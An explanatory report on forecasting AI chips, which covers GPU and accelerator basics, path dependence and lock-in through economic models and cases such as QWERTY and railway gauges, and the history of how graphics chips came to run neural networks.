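# Path dependence and the predictability of AI hardware

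## What does it mean to forecast AI hardware?

AI hardware means the chips people use to train and run neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image generators. Forecasting it means estimating what kind of chips these will be, how fast and cheap they will get, or how many a company or country will own. People who forecast AI itself also use these estimates, because the computing power available to developers is one of the main factors that determine how capable their systems can be.

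The graphics processing unit, or GPU, now the leading AI chip, began as a part for drawing video games. In 1999 Nvidia, then a maker of graphics chips for personal computers, released the GeForce 256 and called it the world's first GPU, though Electronic Design traces the term to at least the 1980s. Nvidia's definition at the time covered only graphics. It described a single chip that handled the geometry and lighting of a 3D scene and processed at least 10 million polygons per second, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Nvidia releases GeForce 256*. Hardly anyone besides PC gamers and technology enthusiasts noticed the release, according to Singh (2024) in *Game-Changer*, a post on Nvidia's blog. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, describes neural networks as "an entirely unimagined use case" for the GPU. By late 2025 Nvidia accounted for over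 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

Whether anyone in 1999 could have forecast the AI hardware of 2026 depends a good deal on what counts as a forecast. To see why, one needs to know what the chips do.

### The arithmetic inside a neural network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. It computes each output as a weighted sum, multiplying every input by its own weight and adding up the products. Training a network means adjusting the weights, also called parameters, until the last layer's outputs are useful.

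Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The first output uses the weights 2 and 1, the second uses 3 and 4. For an item with the input values 1 and 3, the first output is 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 and the second is 3×1 + 4×3 = 15. A second item, with the values 2 and 5, gives 9 and 26. If we write the weights as the rows of one grid and the items as the columns of another, the whole calculation is a matrix multiplication:

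$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 9 \\ 15 & 26 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four answers on the right don't depend on each other, so four people with pocket calculators could each work out one and finish in the time one answer takes.

Real layers are much larger, and the work grows quickly with size. Multiplying an m×k grid by a k×n grid takes 2mkn operations, counting one multiplication and one addition at each step (*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, 2021). The example above takes 16 operations. Multiplying two grids with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns each takes two trillion, spread over a hundred million answers that a machine could in principle compute in parallel. The best AI GPUs perform more than a quadrillion operations per second, according to *What are AI chips,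 and what’s so special about Nvidia’s?* (Young, 2026), so at full speed one would need about two thousandths of a second.

Networks perform other steps between these multiplications, such as rescaling numbers or turning negative ones into zero, but these add very little arithmetic. *Simpler Diffusion (SiD2)* (2024), a paper on image generation, leaves them out of its operation count because they change the total by less than 1%. For language models, a University of Illinois course text from spring 2026 gives the rule of thumb that each word produced takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It puts the largest models at 400 billion to 4 trillion parameters, which works out to 0.8 to 8 trillion operations per word.

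### Chips and their vocabulary

The central processing unit (CPU) is the main chip of an ordinary computer. It is good at long sequences of varied steps in which each step may depend on the one before, but it does only a few things at a time. This makes it well suited to running a web browser but not to multiplying matrices. Hooker adds that a CPU repeatedly sends intermediate results to and from memory through a channel with limited capacity, which networks with many layers soon filled.

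In a GPU, one control unit sends the same instruction to many simple arithmetic units, each of which holds its own numbers. The Illinois text compares this to a kitchen where one chef reads out the recipe and many cooks carry out each step on their own ingredients. This design suits 3D games, which draw a scene by repeating one operation over millions of small triangles. It also happens to suit neural networks, which multiply matrices by repeating one multiply-and-add over millions of pairs of numbers. Researchers only began to exploit this match in the 2000s.

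Other chips give up more flexibility for speed. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), or custom chip, is designed for one kind of job. The best-known ASIC for neural networks is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes as essentially a matrix-multiplication core with a stack of fast memory beside it. OpenAI's Jalapeño, a more recent ASIC, is built for running models (inference) rather than training them. *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI is keeping the chip for itself. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic the buyer can rewire after it leaves the factory, so it is easier to change than an ASIC, but it is usually slower at any given task. GPUs, TPUs and these other chips are all called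 accelerators, meaning chips that do a narrow class of calculations much faster than a general-purpose processor.

These categories overlap. Since 2017 Nvidia has built matrix-multiplication units called Tensor Cores into its data-center GPUs. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a first-generation Tensor Core multiplied two 4×4 matrices, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, in one clock cycle. A modern GPU is therefore already partly a matrix-multiplication machine. A prediction that GPUs will still lead in 2035 might come true even if the leading GPUs have hardly any graphics circuitry left.

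The usual unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers that need not be whole, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. *Megatron-LM* counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, while *Simpler Diffusion* counts the pair as one, so a comparison that doesn't adjust for this can be off by a factor of two.

A chip's speed also means little without the numerical precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic less exact but faster, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI. Some of the past speed-up came from this change, as common formats for AI went from 32 bits down to 8 or 4, but Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

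Memory bandwidth is the rate at which numbers move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. In the small example above, the chip moves twelve numbers (eight in, four out) to do 16 operations. With grids 10,000 wide, it moves 300 million numbers to do two trillion operations, or almost 7,000 per number. The arithmetic units therefore stay busy during large multiplications but wait for data during small ones. The simple steps between multiplications use the arithmetic units even less, because they move every number and do almost no arithmetic on it. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) finds that in ResNet50, an image-recognition network, convolutions (a form of matrix multiplication) make up 99% of the operations but only 36% of the memory traffic. A chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same bandwidth may therefore run a real model only slightly faster.

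A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area. Nodes are named after lengths in nanometers, although these long ago stopped matching the size of any part of the chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues follow Nvidia's data-center GPUs from a 90-nanometer node to one called 4NP, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC tailors to Nvidia's designs.

Finally, CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and it includes libraries of ready-made code for neural networks. A company that moves to another chip has to adapt its programs. In *谷歌加速挑战英伟达？*, an article on Google's challenge to Nvidia, Liu (2026) counts the expense of doing so among Nvidia's main advantages. Economists call this a switching cost, which here means the money, time and lost performance involved in moving work from one type of chip to another.

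### Three things to forecast

The question about 1999 runs together three forecasts that have different answers and call for different evidence.

One kind of forecast is about which type of chip will win. For example, one analyst thinks Google could build more AI accelerators in 2028 than Nvidia sells (Shilov, 2026, *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*). Scoring such a forecast requires a definition of winning. For late 2025, Epoch AI gives Nvidia about half of the chips sold to date but over 66% of the computing capacity. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts the company at about three-fifths of AI computing power in November 2026. Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026) reports figures given that same month by a strategist at JPMorgan's asset management arm. Nvidia took 83% of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025, but its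 GPUs make up only 39% of the computing hardware that frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged to buy. These figures can all be true because they cover different measures and periods. They are also shares for a company, not a type of chip. Nvidia's rival AMD sells GPUs too, so Nvidia's share could fall a lot without any fall in the share held by GPUs.

A forecast can instead concern the rate at which some measure improves, regardless of who makes the chips. An example is how many FLOP/s a dollar of new hardware will buy in 2030 compared with 2026. This measure, called price-performance, can rise even as chips get more expensive. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, which cost $5,700 in 2016, with the H100, which cost $34,000 in 2022. The price rose about sixfold and the computation per dollar seventeenfold, so the newer chip must be around a hundred times as fast. A forecaster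 can plot the price-performance of the best chip available each year and extrapolate the trend without knowing which design will win. This assumes that the trend doesn't depend much on the winning design.

Forecasts of AI hardware also cover who will have how much of it and when, such as how much computing capacity Google will own at the end of 2027. To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents, using the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Even the figures for past quarters are uncertain, since companies rarely publish exact sales, and most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, most of it in TPUs. Such forecasts depend on budgets, factory capacity,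 memory supply, electricity and export law at least as much as on chip design. Measured growth also depends on the unit. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which its raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Nobody in 1999 had much chance of answering the ownership question, partly because Google was a year old and OpenAI did not exist. It is harder to judge whether anyone could have answered the other two, and the GPU's odd origin is relevant to that judgment. A process is path dependent if its long-run outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. Lock-in is a state in which every new adopter chooses the leading technology because it leads, so small inducements no longer change the outcome.

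If AI hardware fits these descriptions, the winning chip type may have depended on events whose importance no forecaster could have judged at the time, such as teenagers' taste for 3D games. (Nvidia had shipped its ten millionth graphics processor by May 1999, according to its own timeline.) After lock-in, forecasting the winner might become rather easy, because the leader would stay the leader. Path dependence much less clearly harms forecasts of the rate of improvement. It would harm them if the losing designs would have improved at a very different pace from the winner. It matters much less if most of the improvement comes from things that all designs share, such as better process nodes.

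### From chips to forecasts of AI

Hardware affects AI through training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Training compute is the number of chips, times the peak FLOP/s of each, times the seconds of training, times the fraction of that peak the chips reach in practice. If a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, each with a peak of a quadrillion FLOP/s, and gets 40% of that peak, the total is about 3.5×10²⁶ operations. Forecasters project each of these factors, then use the past relation between training compute and ability to guess what the resulting models could do. Better algorithms and more data also improve models, so the hardware estimate is only one part of the calculation.

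Two of the factors are hardware forecasts of the kinds described above. The think tank IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an analysis by Epoch AI that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training runs. The type of chip is not a separate factor in that breakdown. It can affect the result only by changing how fast chips improve or how easy they are to get. An error in one of these factors produces a proportional error in the compute forecast. For example, a forecaster who expects price-performance to double twice by some date, when it doubles only once, will overestimate the computing power a fixed budget can buy by a factor of two.

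## How can small events decide which technology wins?

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a 1983 working paper by the economist Brian Arthur, describes a market in which buyers are rational and know exactly what each technology offers them, yet the winner depends on the order in which they happen to arrive. Even a well-informed forecaster would therefore fail to predict the winner. A journal published the paper in 1989, and Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts over 13,000 citations of that version.

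### Two technologies and a coin toss

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, each when an old machine gives out, and each picks A or B and keeps it. Half of them, the R-buyers, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-buyers, naturally prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns to adoption, which means they become more useful or cheaper as more people adopt them. Arthur mainly has in mind learning from use. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved once their designers could learn from real flights.

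A buyer's payoff is the natural value of the technology to that buyer plus a bonus for each earlier adopter. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers who have already adopted A and B, the payoffs are:

| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| R-buyer | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-buyer | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $r$ and $s$ are the bonuses per earlier adopter. R-buyers naturally prefer A, so $a_R$ is larger than $b_R$, and S-buyers naturally prefer B, so $b_S$ is larger than $a_S$.

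Now suppose an observer knows all of these numbers but not the order in which the buyers will arrive. To this observer, each arrival is equally likely to be an R-buyer or an S-buyer. Arthur calls the events that determine the order, such as one machine failing a week before another, "historical small events". They are small in the sense that the observer's knowledge isn't detailed enough to include them, though they may matter a great deal to the people involved.

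Let $d = n_A - n_B$ be A's lead. At first R-buyers choose A and S-buyers choose B, so $d$ goes up or down by one with equal probability, which makes it a random walk. This goes on until one technology is far enough ahead to win over the buyers who naturally prefer the other. An S-buyer switches to A when $a_S + s\,n_A > b_S + s\,n_B$, and an R-buyer switches to B when $b_R + r\,n_B > a_R + r\,n_A$. Rearranging gives two barriers:

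$$d > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s} \quad\text{(everyone chooses A)} \qquad\qquad d < -\frac{a_R - b_R}{r} \quad\text{(everyone chooses B)}$$

A's lead can only grow once it passes the upper barrier, and can only shrink once it passes the lower one. Mathematicians call these barriers absorbing because the walk never returns after crossing one. Economists say the market has then locked in.

A's chance of winning follows from the distances to the barriers. Call the distance to the upper one $U$ and the distance to the lower one $L$. Because the coin is fair, the average of $d$ over all possible histories stays at zero, where it started. In the end $d$ is either $U$, with probability $p$, or $-L$, with probability $1-p$. So $pU - (1-p)L = 0$, which gives $p = L/(L+U)$. Putting the payoffs back in:

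$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{s\,(a_R - b_R)}{s\,(a_R - b_R) + r\,(b_S - a_S)}$$

The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example of the model in a survey of the subject. An R-buyer starts with a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, an S-buyer has the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. A natural preference is therefore worth 2, and a lead of 2/0.1 = 20 adopters outweighs it, assuming that a buyer who finds the two equally good goes with the leader. The barriers are at plus and minus 20, and each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning.

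If A gets 10 ahead, the upper barrier is 10 steps away and the lower one 30, so A's chance of winning rises to 30/40, or 75%. From an even start, lock-in takes 400 adoptions on average. Each adoption changes the squared lead from $d^2$ to either $(d+1)^2$ or $(d-1)^2$, which average $d^2 + 1$. The squared lead therefore grows by one per adoption on average, and it has to reach 20², or 400.

### Early and late forecasts

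These odds make the winner hard to forecast early on. If seven of the first ten buyers choose A, it has a 70% share and a lead of 4, but its chance of winning is only 24/40, or 60%. With a lead of 19, its chance is 97.5%, and with a lead of 20 it has won. Market share is a poor guide to how close a technology is to winning, because it wins by reaching a fixed lead. For example, A has already won when it has 110 adopters and B has 90, although its share is only 55%.

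Timing matters in the same way to anyone trying to change the result. Suppose a government pays every buyer of B an extra 0.5 from the start. This moves the barriers to plus 25 and minus 15, and A's chance of winning falls from 50% to 37.5%. If the government waits until A leads by more than 25, the same payment changes nobody's choice. By the time A leads by 70, even the S-buyers, who prefer B, would need more than 5 each to choose it. Arthur therefore advises governments with a clear favorite to tilt the process at the outset.

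The effect of early luck fades if there are no increasing returns. When adoption doesn't change how attractive a technology is, R-buyers always choose A and S-buyers always choose B, so A's share approaches one half as the coin tosses average out. When adoption makes a technology less attractive, as happens when power companies use up the best sites for dams, buyers turn away from whichever technology is ahead, and the share again ends up near one half.

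Luck also matters much less if a small majority of buyers naturally prefers one technology. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for unequal groups. In the example above, A has a 69% chance of winning if 51% of buyers prefer it, and a 98% chance if 55% do. Luck matters more when increasing returns are stronger, because a technology needs a smaller lead to win. If each earlier adopter adds 0.4 instead of 0.1, a lead of 5 is enough, and the technology with the 55% majority wins only 73% of the time. How well anyone can forecast the winner therefore depends on how evenly matched the technologies are and how fast adoption improves them.

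### When the worse technology wins

In the example so far, nobody can say in advance which technology will win, but buyers as a group do equally well either way, so an unpredictable outcome can be efficient. In a second example from Arthur's 1989 article, the outcome is predictable but can be inefficient. All buyers are alike, and with $n$ earlier adopters, A gives each buyer a benefit of 10 + 0.1$n$ and B gives 4 + 0.3$n$.

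The first buyer compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and does the same, as does everyone after that. Yet B's payoff would have matched A's at 30 adopters, when both would be 13, and exceeded it from there. If 100 buyers all choose A, their payoffs total 1,495, compared with 1,885 if they had all chosen B. No single buyer made a mistake, since each took the better option available at the time. The outcome is still predictable, because the order of arrival makes no difference and an observer who knew the payoffs could name the winner before the first sale.

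The two examples also differ in how much the winner matters to a forecast of progress. In the coin-toss example, a technology with 1,000 adopters gives a payoff of 110 to a buyer who naturally prefers it, whether it is A or B, so a forecaster could predict that figure without knowing which would win. In the other example, the payoff at 1,000 adopters is 110 for A and 304 for B. Forecasts of chip speed and cost are therefore safer if rival chip types are evenly matched, like the technologies in the coin-toss example.

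### What the order of events changes

A Pólya urn is a simpler process that also magnifies early luck. The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. You draw one at random, put it back with another ball of the same color, and repeat. The first draw moves the maroon share from a half to either a third or two thirds. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles down, but at a level that could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) gives 80% and 63% as possible results.

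In this urn the losing color keeps turning up, so there is no lock-in. It may fit better than Arthur's model when rivals coexist at market shares fixed by early luck. Arthur's model can also produce coexistence if the gains from adoption eventually run out, because buyers then go back to choosing by natural preference and both technologies can keep a share.

Page uses variations on the urn to separate several ideas that people often call path dependence. In one variation, the person drawing adds a ball of the opposite color each time. Each draw then depends on the earlier ones, but the urn always approaches an even split. Similarly, a company may buy a certain chip because its programs already run on it, and the market may still end up where it would have gone anyway. Showing that this year's choice depended on last year's therefore doesn't show that early choices decided which technology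 won.

Page also distinguishes processes in which the order of past outcomes matters from those in which only their totals do. Page calls the second kind "phat-dependent" (an anagram of "path"). The Pólya urn is an example, because six maroon and four brown draws leave the urn in the same state whatever their order. A buyer in Arthur's model also looks only at totals, but the order in which buyers arrive still decides the winner. If 20 R-buyers arrive before 20 S-buyers, all 40 choose A, but if the S-buyers arrive first, all 40 choose B.

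Page shows that increasing returns don't guarantee path dependence. If one technology's returns are much stronger than its rivals', it wins whatever happens early on. Page's example is the gasoline car. Electric cars outsold it at first, but drivers could carry gasoline in a can, and most Americans lived in the countryside, far from electricity. Page thinks gasoline would win almost every time if history were rerun.

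Arthur reads the early car market differently. He argues that gasoline pulled ahead of steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were temporarily better, and that large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to gasoline. He cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam engine could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. The two accounts concern different losing technologies, so both could be right. Both also rely heavily on guesses about what would have happened otherwise, as do other claims of this kind. The management scholars Jean-Philippe Vergne and Rodolphe Durand made this complaint about the whole field in 2010, and urged researchers to move from historical case studies to simulations, experiments and the systematic study of counterfactuals.

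### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) is the best-known case study. In the late 1860s Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, was building a typewriter whose typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. Over six years of improving the machine, he rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout now called QWERTY. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Rivals were selling typewriters without typebars, and some of these had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

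Touch typing appeared late in the 1880s, and its inventors had worked it out for Remington's keyboard. David argues that three conditions then locked the market in:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter was useful to an office only if its typists knew the layout, so the machine and the skill had to match.
- **Economies of scale.** Each office that bought QWERTY gave typists a reason to learn it, and each typist who learned it gave offices a reason to buy it.
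- **Quasi-irreversibility of investment.** Typists could not cheaply retrain. Manufacturers could cheaply change their keys, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, even though the jams that had inspired the layout were no longer a good reason to use it.

David claims that an accident of timing selected QWERTY and that the world has a much worse keyboard as a result. He based the second claim on the layout that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. David wrote that Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) puts the reported gain in output at about 74%. It also notes that Dvorak was then a Navy commander and the efficiency expert looking for ways to speed up production, which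 is a reason to be cautious about the result. The US government ran its own trial in 1956 and kept QWERTY.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. According to Puffert, ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6%. Puffert also reports an estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Both figures are far below the Navy's, and Puffert accepts that switching would cost more than it gained.

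The claim about timing has held up better. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with David's argument about typing schools. They said manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but gave no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years that mattered. QWERTY therefore plausibly won by accident, though it is a poor example of such an accident being expensive.

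### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis then attacked the general theory. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they grant that the past influences the future but object to the stronger claim that it traps people in bad choices, which they call "the version that implies that markets cannot be trusted." In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they distinguish these claims by dividing path dependence into three degrees.

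First-degree path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. If two keyboards are equally good and one becomes standard by chance, nobody is worse off. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be regrettable, but nobody could have known this at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people knew or could have known of a better option, and adopting it would have been worth the cost, but they failed to do so. Liebowitz and Margolis think this is very rare, because anyone who spots such an opportunity can make money by organizing the switch.

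David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that these degrees grade outcomes by how wasteful they are, whereas path dependence is a property of the process that leads to them. David uses "lock-in" to mean that a market has entered a state it won't leave without an outside shock, whether that state is good, bad or neither. He adds that third-degree path dependence is rare partly by definition, because if everyone would gain from a switch even after paying all the costs of arranging it, we would expect them to have switched already. The cost of escaping a bad standard may itself be a loss that a different early choice would have avoided.

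David's use of the term is the relevant one for forecasting, because a harmless accident makes the winner just as hard to predict as a harmful one does. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that a theory based on efficiency can't predict which of several equally efficient options will win.

British coal wagons are an awkward example for their doubts about third-degree cases. Railways in Britain were still hauling coal in very small wagons well into the twentieth century. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that modern wagons, with the track facilities to go with them, would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, regulations protected their rights, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalized both industries after the Second World War. Puffert isn't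 sure that this counts as third-degree, because Scott didn't work out what it would have cost to change the regulations earlier. Either way, the loss was large and lasted a long time, even though many people in the industry had a motive to end it.

### Reactors from submarines, railways from coal carts

Nuclear power is one of the standard cases closest to the story of the GPU, because its leading technology was also first developed for another purpose. Most civilian reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow down the neutrons. The economist Robin Cowan traced the design to the power plants of nuclear submarines. As Puffert summarizes Cowan's argument, the United States rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War because it cared more about quickly demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology than about finding the best design. Engineers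 then gained experience with light water, which made it the sensible choice for later reactors.

Cowan also argued that other designs might have been better if they had received as much development. This claim is much harder to establish. Liebowitz and Margolis say that nobody can refute a similar claim about electric cars, since it depends on what engineers would have learned from work they never did. The same objection applies to any claim that another kind of chip would have served AI better than the GPU.

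David stresses that in such cases, including that of light water, the people who made the early choices generally acted deliberately and for sensible reasons of their own. They just weren't thinking about the larger system that others would later build on their work. The needs of a submarine were a major concern for the Navy, but for someone forecasting civilian power they were a small event in Arthur's sense.

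The width of railway track is better evidence that chance can decide which technology wins. The engineer George Stephenson had worked on a mining tramway near Newcastle, where horses pulled carts on rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. He used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, while his rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. The railway opened in 1830 and became a model for others elsewhere. Over half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's gauge, although engineers have usually favored a wider one.

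Comparing separate regions also comes close to rerunning history for railway gauges. New lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, so if early choices were decisive, different regions should have ended up with different gauges, and they did. North America had six in wide use by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina each still have three. Some of this variety reflects terrain and changes in locomotive design, but Puffert finds that the gauge in a new region often depended on who happened to be in charge.

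### Technologies with owners

Arthur assumed that nobody owns the competing technologies. That assumption fits track gauges and keyboard layouts fairly well, but not chips, whose makers can lose money on early customers in the hope of earning it back, as Nvidia did when it paid to develop CUDA.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership can prevent the worse technology from winning. Take the example in which A is worth 10 + 0.1$n$ to a buyer and B is worth 4 + 0.3$n$, where $n$ is the number of people who have already adopted that technology. A company that owned B could offer the first buyer 6 to make up the difference, the second 5.7, the third 5.4 and so on. After 20 sales, the company would have spent 63, and B would match A without a subsidy. If another 80 buyers then arrived, B would be worth 948 more to them in total than A, which would still have no adopters. The company could recover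 the 63 many times over by raising its price. The owner of A could also pay people to adopt it, but A creates less value in the long run, so its owner can't afford to bid as much.

This works only if the owner of B can foresee the payoffs and has the money to wait for them. Puffert's main criticism of Liebowitz and Margolis is that the cases David and Arthur care about usually involve poor foresight. Subsidies can also favor the worse technology if its owner is richer or more confident. When technologies have owners, the order in which customers arrive matters less to a forecaster, and the companies' plans and finances matter more.

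Home video recorders are an example of such a contest. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 with cassettes that held one hour, and it had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its rival JVC, part of the Matsushita group, chose a larger cassette for its VHS format to fit two hours. The American company RCA wanted to sell a machine that could record a whole football game, and Matsushita built RCA a four-hour version within six weeks. RCA began selling VHS recorders in the summer of 1977 for $1,000. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines, cut its price to $996, but VHS was ahead within months. By 1983 Betamax had 12% of the world market.

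Arthur later used this contest as an example of increasing returns. Video shops stocked more films in the more popular format, which attracted more buyers to it. He also suggested that the market had chosen badly if Betamax had the better picture, as many people believed. Four comparisons by *Consumer Reports*, cited by Liebowitz and Margolis, don't support that belief. VHS won two, Betamax won one, and one was a tie. Puffert adds that film rental took off only after VHS had a strong lead, so rental can't explain how VHS got ahead.

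It is less clear whether VHS won on its merits alone. Liebowitz and Margolis emphasize its longer playing time and note that it also won in Europe and Japan. If luck had decided the contest, different formats might have won in different places, as happened with railway gauges. But the same manufacturers supplied all these markets, so the outcomes weren't independent. Michael Cusumano and colleagues, whom Puffert cites, found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. The researchers also credit JVC's decision to share its format with several major competitors, while Sony went ahead without major partners.

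Betamax had a head start, but this did not lead to lock-in. Playing time was a better predictor of the outcome, and it was known before the contest was over. RCA had already said publicly that a home recorder needed at least two hours of tape to succeed.

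## How did graphics chips come to run neural networks?

In the 1990s, the companies that made graphics chips competed to sell them for video games and had no plans for neural networks. Over the next two decades they changed their chips several times, and each change made neural networks easier to run. At first they made these changes mainly to improve how games looked. Later Nvidia also designed for scientists, and it didn't start redesigning the chip for AI until the mid-2010s.

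### From fixed functions to short programs

Nvidia released its first chip, the NV1, in 1995, hoping to set its own standard for game developers. According to Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Source of Nvidia's Power in the AI Industry*, Microsoft then built a different standard, Direct3D, into PCs that ran its software. Such standards gave developers a common list of drawing operations, which chipmakers wired into their chips. A chip moved triangles into place, lit them, worked out which pixels each one covered and colored those pixels. These steps were fixed, though developers could change their settings. The chips also stored at most one byte, or 256 levels, for each of red, green and blue.

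Even the graphics chips of 2001 could multiply matrices. Games needed them to multiply one image by another, for example to darken a brick wall in shadow, and to add images together. Matrix multiplication needs only multiplication and addition. Larsen and McAllister (2001) multiplied matrices this way in *Fast Matrix Multiplies Using Graphics Hardware* and measured a speed-up. But the chips' precision was too low for most practical purposes, and the paper describes the work as "forward looking research."

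Chipmakers soon removed much of this obstacle for their own reasons. From 2001 they let developers replace some of the fixed steps with short programs called shaders. A vertex shader runs once for each corner of a triangle and a pixel shader once for each pixel, so a studio could write its own effects for water or skin. The chips also began to store colors as floating-point numbers, which was useful for engines with advanced lighting. Moravanszky (2003), in *Dense Matrix Algebra on the GPU*, thought this change was perhaps the most important innovation of that generation of chips. Thompson, Hahn and Oskin (2002), in *Using Modern Graphics Architectures for General-Purpose Computing*, had already used the new flexibility to run matrix multiplications and logic puzzles on a graphics card and compared its speed with a CPU's.

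These researchers still had to express their arithmetic as drawing commands. *GPU implementation of neural networks* (Oh and Jung, 2004) describes the method. The programmer stored each of the two matrices as a texture, an image that a game would normally paste onto a surface, and then told the chip to draw a single rectangle covering the whole screen. For each pixel, the pixel shader read one row of the first texture and one column of the second, multiplied them number by number, added up the products and output the sum as the pixel's color. With the two-by-two matrices from the start of this report, the screen would have four pixels, with color values of 5, 9, 15 and 26.

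It wasn't yet clear that this was worth the trouble. In May 2004, Slashdot's *Using GPUs For General-Purpose Computing* quoted a paper in which a GPU multiplied 1,500-by-1,500 matrices 3.2 times as fast as a CPU. Fatahalian, Sugerman and Hanrahan (2004) found in *Understanding the Efficiency of GPU Algorithms for Matrix-Matrix Multiplication* that even near-optimal GPU programs were much less efficient than the best CPU programs. Both results may be right, because a GPU's speed advantage depends heavily on how well the CPU code is written.

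Fatahalian and colleagues also explained the problem. Multiplying two matrices that each have 1,500 rows and 1,500 columns uses every number 1,500 times. A CPU keeps such numbers in a cache, a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. The GPUs of 2004 could do more arithmetic than a CPU in each clock cycle but fetched less data from their nearest cache, so much of their arithmetic capacity went unused.

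### Brook and CUDA

Ian Buck, a doctoral student at Stanford, worked on letting programmers use GPUs without having to present their calculations as graphics. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) extended the programming language C so that a programmer could write a function and apply it to a whole stream of data. The Brook software then translated the function and data into shaders and textures. Buck's doctoral thesis, *Stream computing on graphics hardware* (2006), explains that GPUs were attractive because one costing a few hundred dollars had a peak speed of over 60 billion FLOP/s, far above an ordinary CPU's.

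Stanford researchers were interested in this style of computing apart from its use in games. Buck's *Stream Computing on Graphics Hardware* cites a 2003 paper on Merrimac, a design for a supercomputer that would process streams of data. The paper's first author, Bill Dally, later became Nvidia's chief scientist. By 2005 Buck was working at Nvidia, where he led the development of CUDA.

GPUs used to have separate units for vertex shaders and pixel shaders, so a scene with many tiny triangles could overload the vertex units while the pixel units sat idle. In 2006, as Del Sozzo and colleagues recount, Nvidia replaced both with a single kind of core that could do either job. This helped games, but it also turned the GPU into a large array of identical, fairly general processors. Nvidia launched CUDA the same year, which let programmers use those processors from a language much like C without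 mentioning triangles or textures.

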